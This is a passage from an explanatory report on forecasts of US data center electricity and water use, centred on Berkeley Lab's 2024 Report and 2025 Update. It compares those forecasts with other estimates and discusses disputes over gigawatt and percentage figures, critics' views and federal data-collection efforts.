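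The age of the data cannot be the whole explanation, because the IEA has since updated its forecast and hardly changed it. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts data center electricity use worldwide at 485 TWh in 2025 and 950 TWh in 2030. Berkeley Lab's Reference Case adds about 415 TWh in the United States alone over those five years, nearly nine tenths of the growth the IEA expects worldwide. Both forecasts can be right only if data center demand outside the United States barely grows, but the IEA's 2025 forecast had China alone adding 175 TWh between 2024 and 2030.

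The IEA's figures for 2025 support Berkeley Lab's forecast. The IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand* put growth in US electricity demand at 2% that year and attributed around half of it to data centers. That half is about 40 TWh, almost exactly what the Reference Case adds between 2024 and 2025. The data center portion is still an estimate, though. The International Data Center Authority, a think tank, estimated that US data centers used 256 TWh, or 6% of the country's electricity, according to E&E News' *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%*. That is somewhat higher than the Reference Case's figure of about 234 TWh for 2025.

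Forecasts for 2030 differ much more than estimates of current use. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) reports that EPRI compared nine recent projections for 2030, which ranged from 235 TWh to more than 1,000 TWh. The lowest is about equal to Berkeley Lab's forecast for data center use in 2025. The Energy Information Administration's forecast is also low compared with Berkeley Lab's, with servers using 446 to 818 TWh by 2050, according to OK Energy Today's *Data center electricity use on the rise* (2026). Berkeley Lab's Reference Case projects that servers will use about 425 TWh in 2030, which is already close to the low end of the agency's range for 2050.

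Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) started from individual buildings in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, a study led by researchers at Harvard. They identified 403 hyperscale sites that operated between May 2024 and April 2025 and checked them against satellite images. They estimated that these sites used about 82 TWh (range 68 to 99 TWh) over those 12 months, or 1.8% of US electricity. Virginia had 142 of the sites and about a quarter of their electricity use.

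The researchers had no meter readings either, so they multiplied each site's electrical capacity by an assumed average load. The 403 sites had an average capacity of 39.9 MW, or about 16 GW in all. At a load of 58%, they would use 82 TWh a year. The range reflects assumed loads from 48% to 70%.

The estimate by Guidi and colleagues is only a partial check on Berkeley Lab's 192 TWh because it leaves out small server rooms, most other commercial data centers and an unknown number of hyperscale sites. They compared their result with about 120 TWh derived from the IEA's figures and estimated that they had captured 56% to 82% of hyperscale electricity use. But that percentage rises when they assume a higher load for the same list of sites, so it doesn't measure how many sites are missing.

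## How has the report been used, and what is disputed?

Two administrations with opposing energy policies have used the 2024 Report to support their plans. Many of the arguments about the report are about what its figures in gigawatts and percentages mean.

### Use by government and the press

When the U.S. Department of Energy announced the report on December 20, 2024, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm attributed the growth in demand to investment in American industry and said, "We can meet this growth with clean energy." The department used the announcement to promote its work on geothermal and nuclear power, energy storage, and the reuse of retired coal sites for data centers.

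News coverage focused on the top of the report's range. Reuters' *US data-center power use could nearly triple by 2028, DOE-backed report says* and Plautz (2024), in *Data center energy demand could triple by 2028*, both opened with the possibility that data centers would use as much as 12% of the country's electricity. The report does not present that figure as more likely than 6.7%, the low end of its range.

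By July 2025 the U.S. Department of Energy had new leaders, who used Berkeley Lab's report to argue for keeping old power plants open. The department's *Resource Adequacy Report* (2025), which responded to an executive order on grid reliability, concluded that the expected hours of power shortage per year would rise a hundredfold by 2030 if plants closed as planned while demand grew, and 34-fold even without closures.

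Those results depend partly on an assumption that data centers will add 50 GW of load by 2030. The department said this was in line with "central projections" from EPRI and Berkeley Lab, but the 2024 Report has no central projection and stops at 2028. Its range implies that data centers' average draw will rise by 17 to 46 GW between 2023 and 2028. The department's chart shows additions of 33 GW and 68 GW for Berkeley Lab's low and high cases, so the department apparently extended the range to 2030 and picked a number near the middle. The assumption has held up well so far, as Berkeley Lab's own Reference Case, published a year later, adds about 52 GW of average draw between 2024 and 2030.

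The Congressional Research Service, Congress's research staff, quoted the 176 TWh estimate in August 2025 and repeated it in a May 2026 revision, along with the projection that consumption could double or triple by 2028. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt 2026), a report for Congress dated September 1, uses the 2025 Update instead for both current and future electricity use.

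Lawson and colleagues cite the 2024 Report for the statement that computing equipment uses roughly half of a data center's electricity, but the report's own estimate of the national average in 2023 is about 70%. Half would mean a PUE of 2, which is typical of a small or badly cooled site. Using the lower figure overstates how much electricity better cooling could save.

Outside government, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was still citing the 2024 Report's projection in June 2026, the month the 2025 Update came out. ARI's *Information is Power* (2026) argues for requiring data centers to disclose more.

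### Gigawatts of demand and gigawatts of capacity

The 2024 Report estimates 2028 capacity at 74 to 132 GW, assuming 50% utilization, but calls this "total power demand". Reuters then reported it as data centers' "annual energy use". A reader who treated those figures as average power draw and multiplied them by the hours in a year would get about 650 to 1,160 TWh, twice what the report projects.

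The 2025 Update uses a clearer term, interconnection capacity, for the maximum grid power requested for a data center. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers will need 148 GW of interconnection capacity in 2030 in the Reference Case, an increase of 17.4 GW a year from 2024. They kept the 50% assumption, and they cite a 2025 analysis by energy researcher Tyler Norris on why it is difficult to convert between energy and capacity without data on average demand, peak demand and connection size.

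Utilization of 50% can be consistent with claims that data centers run around the clock at 90% or more, because the higher number is often a load factor, which compares a facility's average draw with its own peak. For example, a data center that has a 100-megawatt connection, peaks at 55 megawatts and averages 50 has a load factor of 91%, but on average it uses only half of its connection's capacity.

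A modest change in the assumed utilization rate shifts the capacity estimate by tens of gigawatts. The table applies different rates to the 2024 Report's range. The Harvard-led study of hyperscale sites used 58% as its central value and 70% as its highest.

| Utilization of capacity | 2028, low (GW) | 2028, high (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (2024 Report) | 74 | 132 |
| 58% | 64 | 114 |
| 70% | 53 | 95 |
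| 100% (equal to average draw) | 37 | 66 |

Using one utilization rate for both ends of the range also probably makes the 2024 Report's range of 74 to 132 GW too wide. Part of the gap between the low and high cases comes from how hard the servers work, and a server needs the same grid connection whether it is busy or idle. Smith and colleagues account for this in their High Inference Energy scenario, which uses more electricity than the Reference Case but has the same equipment. They leave capacity at 148 GW, so utilization rises to about 60%.

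Smith and colleagues also caution that the country does not need to build a gigawatt of power plants for every gigawatt of interconnection capacity. Some data centers will build their own plants. An industry analysis cited by Lawson and colleagues found that developers of a quarter of planned capacity intended to do so, although only about 2% of that on-site power was running by mid-2026. Other data centers can use less power when supplies are tight. In Texas, the forecast peak for summer 2026 was 3.7 GW lower than for the previous summer because grid operators could order more data centers to cut back in an emergency.

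Forecasts from market analysts are hard to compare with Berkeley Lab's for the same reasons. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) puts installed capacity at 118 GW in 2030 and 194 GW in 2035. The 2030 figure is well below Berkeley Lab's 148 GW, but BloombergNEF's installed capacity may not be the same measure as Berkeley Lab's interconnection capacity. Data centers with 118 GW of capacity would use about 517 TWh a year at 50% utilization, near the 2025 Update's lower bound, and about 724 TWh at 70%, well above the Reference Case.

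The Department of Energy's grid study may have run into this problem. It treats all the forecasts it compares as average load, including one of 109 GW in additional load by 2030 from S&P Global, one of the firms that supplied data for the 2024 Report. An extra 109 GW running all year would use about 955 TWh, more than Berkeley Lab's upper bound for all US data centers combined. S&P may have expected far more growth than anyone else, or its number may refer to capacity.

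Forecasts also differ in which buildings they count. ARI points out that the 2024 Report defines data centers broadly. A forecast that starts from developers' announcements will miss most of the small sites the report includes.

Shehabi and colleagues warned in slides about the report that a data center's nameplate capacity, the load its designers planned for, does not necessarily relate to its peak load or to any other measure that could be used to estimate consumption. It is therefore safest to compare forecasts that have the same scope, and to compare them in terawatt-hours.

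### What the percentages depend on

The 2024 Report assumes the same national total for 2028, about 4,850 TWh, at both ends of its range for data centers, so higher data center use leaves less electricity for the rest of the economy. Other users' consumption grows by 18% over the five years to 2028 in the low case and by 12% in the high case. The 2024 Report does not explain why more AI servers would mean less electricity for homes and factories.

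Other assumptions about the rest of the economy change the shares somewhat.

| Electricity used by everyone else in 2028 | Share at 325 TWh | Share at 580 TWh |
|---|---|---|
| 4,525 TWh (low case) or 4,270 TWh (high case), as the report implies | 6.7% | 12.0% |
| 4,525 TWh in both cases | 6.7% | 11.4% |
| About 3,820 TWh, the same as in 2023 | 7.8% | 13.2% |

The uncertainty about data centers themselves is much larger than these differences, but the choice of total matters more when comparing forecasts made at different times. The 2025 Update's central figure for 2030 is 649 TWh, 69 TWh more than the 2024 Report's upper figure for 2028. The two figures look similar as percentages, at 11.8% and 12%, because the 2025 Update uses a larger total.

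Headlines have sometimes confused growth in data centers' share of US electricity use with growth in their consumption. Reuters' "nearly triple" fits the share's rise from 4.4% to 12%, but consumption at the top of the range would be 3.3 times the 2023 level. Marshall (2026), in *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*, correctly reports that the share could more than double. But the doubling in the headline refers to electricity use, which more than triples in the Reference Case and rises 2.7-fold even at the lower bound.

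### Do the forecasts run too high or too low?

The best-known critics who think demand forecasts are too high have mostly focused on utilities. One is Jonathan Koomey, a co-author of the 2024 Report. Koomey Analytics' *New report out today* introduces a guide, written with the Bipartisan Policy Center, that examines claims of unprecedented growth and finds that national and regional demand trends differ. In Canary Media's *Utilities are flying blind on data center demand*, Koomey objects that many utilities are under pressure to spend billions of dollars without knowing which data centers developers will build, where, or how much power they will need. This objection is consistent with Koomey's work on the 2024 Report, which gives a national range and does not recommend what any utility should build.

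London Economics International, a consulting firm, made a more quantitative case in *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025), which the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, commissioned. The paper cites the 2024 Report as a source and directs its criticism at forecasts by utilities and grid operators. The firm points to duplicate requests, which Berkeley Lab also warned about, and to utilities' incentives. A regulated utility earns a return on the plants and power lines it builds, so it has little reason to be skeptical when a customer asks for more power. If the customer never arrives, other customers may have to pay for what was built.

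The consultants then tested the forecasts against the supply of chips:

1. They added up data center forecasts from utilities and grid operators covering 77% of US generating capacity, using the low case where there was one. Demand rose from just under 9 GW in 2024 to 65 GW in 2030.
2. They estimated how much power each AI chip needs, including its share of cooling and other equipment, and worked out how many chips the growth would require.
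3. They compared that number with likely world production, assuming that it grows by 10.7% a year.

On these assumptions, new chips worldwide could support 63 GW of additional demand from 2025 to 2030. The US forecasts projected 57 GW, or 90% of that, although the United States buys slightly less than half of the world's chips.

Berkeley Lab's method starts from chip sales, so it avoids the error that the consultants were looking for. But the 2025 Update would do no better on their test, since its Reference Case adds about 52 GW of average draw in the United States. Either that forecast is too high or the consultants underestimated chip supply. The newer sales data favor the second explanation. In the IDC figures that Smith and colleagues use, annual accelerator shipments grow from seven million in 2024 to 19 million in 2030, about 18% a year, and newer chips use more power than older ones.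 But those figures are also a forecast, and Berkeley Lab's result is based on the same one.

Construction delays give the skeptics more support. Lawson and colleagues cite a May 2026 analysis in which Goldman Sachs expected only 50% to 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next year or two to open on time. That month NERC reported that grid operators in many regions had lowered their summer forecasts because large customers were connecting more slowly than planned. NERC still expected peak demand to be 11 GW higher than in 2025, mainly because of data centers. In Berkeley Lab's Reference Case, average data center demand rises by about 8 GW between 2025 and 2026. Peak and average demand are different measures, but NERC's forecast suggests that growth on that scale is at least plausible.

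Other analysts have been raising their forecasts. BloombergNEF's forecast of 118 GW for 2030 is 52% higher than the one it made in December 2025, and its forecast for 2035 rose by 83%. It raised them mainly because developers had announced another 101 GW of projects. BloombergNEF was not responding to Berkeley Lab, but the change suggests that forecasts made in 2024 may be too low for the years after 2028. Announcements are weak evidence, however, because developers finish many projects late or not at all. BloombergNEF seems to have discounted them, since its 2030 forecast rose by only about 40 GW.

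Shehabi and colleagues share the critics' concern about who pays for mistakes. Some utilities have asked regulators to approve rates that would put all the risk on data centers. This would protect other customers but could slow construction. Shehabi and colleagues call for research on contracts that divide the risk, and on "demand bidding", in which large customers would bid for future power supplies much as power plants now bid to provide them.

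### Private data and public surveys

Outside researchers cannot fully check Berkeley Lab's totals, because recounting the servers requires buying shipment data from market research firms. But the method and most of the assumptions are public, so anyone can test the effect of a different idle power or PUE.

The firms' chip totals are also estimates. According to Smith and colleagues, analysts estimate total accelerator revenue and convert it to a number of chips using modeled average prices. They check the results against manufacturers' reports, factory investment and memory supply. Custom chips are especially hard to count because their makers usually report revenue for all customers together, and the companies that use them rarely say how many they have.

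Berkeley Lab has responded by comparing several releases of the IDC data with each other and with Omdia's estimates. This shows how much analysts' figures vary, but not whether any of them are right. Smith and colleagues also note that EPRI, Goldman Sachs and Boston Consulting Group made broadly similar estimates of past use, roughly 150 to 200 TWh for 2023. This agreement supports Berkeley Lab's estimate only to the extent that the other groups used different data.

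The 2024 Report recommended publishing a new report every year or two and creating a repository to which companies would send data on their energy use. An independent body would remove the companies' names and publish combined figures, as already happens in other industries. The report also proposed a test facility where researchers could measure equipment directly. Shehabi and colleagues found that almost no companies that disclose their electricity use also report the computing capacity and type of work involved. Without those details, even accurate electricity data would not show why consumption was rising.

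A government survey could supply much of this, but early attempts have been small. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistical agency, reported in 2021 on a trial survey of 50 data centers that received nine responses, according to the Congressional Research Service. In March 2026, the agency launched three more trials, covering Texas, Washington state, and northern Virginia and Washington, DC. The agency's *EIA launches pilot survey on energy use at data centers* (2026) lists 196 companies that it planned to ask about electricity consumption, energy sources, the site and its servers. Each company would report on at least one data center.

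Participation in the trials was voluntary. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, who wanted a mandatory annual survey, the U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) said the approval it used for the trials did not allow it to require answers. The EIA told Warren and Senator Josh Hawley that it planned a mandatory survey after the trials, which were due to end by September 30, 2026, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). It must first notify the public and allow comment. A Senate bill, the Clean Cloud Act of 2025, would authorize the EIA and the Environmental Protection Agency to collect annual electricity data from data centers and cryptocurrency mines.

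None of this had produced a national total by September 1, 2026, when Lawson and colleagues wrote that comprehensive statistics on consumption were still not available. A mandatory survey could provide that total. If it also recorded how busy servers are and how much power they use when idle, its results would test the two assumptions about inference that the industry's experts could not agree on.

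### Water figures

The water estimates require even more caution than the electricity estimates, because power plants consume most of the water in the 2024 Report's total, and their share depends heavily on the accounting method.

The Congressional Research Service illustrates data centers' water use with an IEA estimate that a 100-megawatt US data center consumes about 2 million liters a day. On-site use accounts for 725,000 liters of that, or a little under 40%, compared with about 8% in the 2024 Report's national totals for 2023.

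The 2024 Report and the IEA roughly agree on how much water a data center uses on site. At the 2024 Report's averages, a site that draws 100 megawatts all day uses about 900,000 liters a day. They disagree about the water used to generate its electricity, which is nearly 11 million liters a day at the 2024 Report's average of 4.52 liters per kilowatt-hour, but less than 1.3 million in the IEA's estimate. One likely reason is that Shehabi and colleagues count evaporation from the reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams. Those reservoirs often store water for farms and cities too, so it is debatable how much of the evaporation should be attributed to electricity.

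Regional figures also differ widely from the national average, because a local grid's water use depends on its mix of power plants. Some cooling systems save water by using more electricity, so a company can reduce the water it uses on site while increasing the amount consumed at power plants.

Projections to 2028 are even less certain. Shehabi and colleagues expect hyperscale centers alone to consume 60 to 124 billion liters on site that year, compared with 66 billion for all data centers in 2023. They did not project the water used to generate electricity, which would also require forecasting which power plants will be running. Masanet reports forecasts of electricity use in 2030 that range from 235 TWh to more than 1,000 TWh. If power plants still consumed 4.52 liters per kilowatt-hour, generating that electricity would consume from about 1.1 trillion liters to more than 4.5 trillion.
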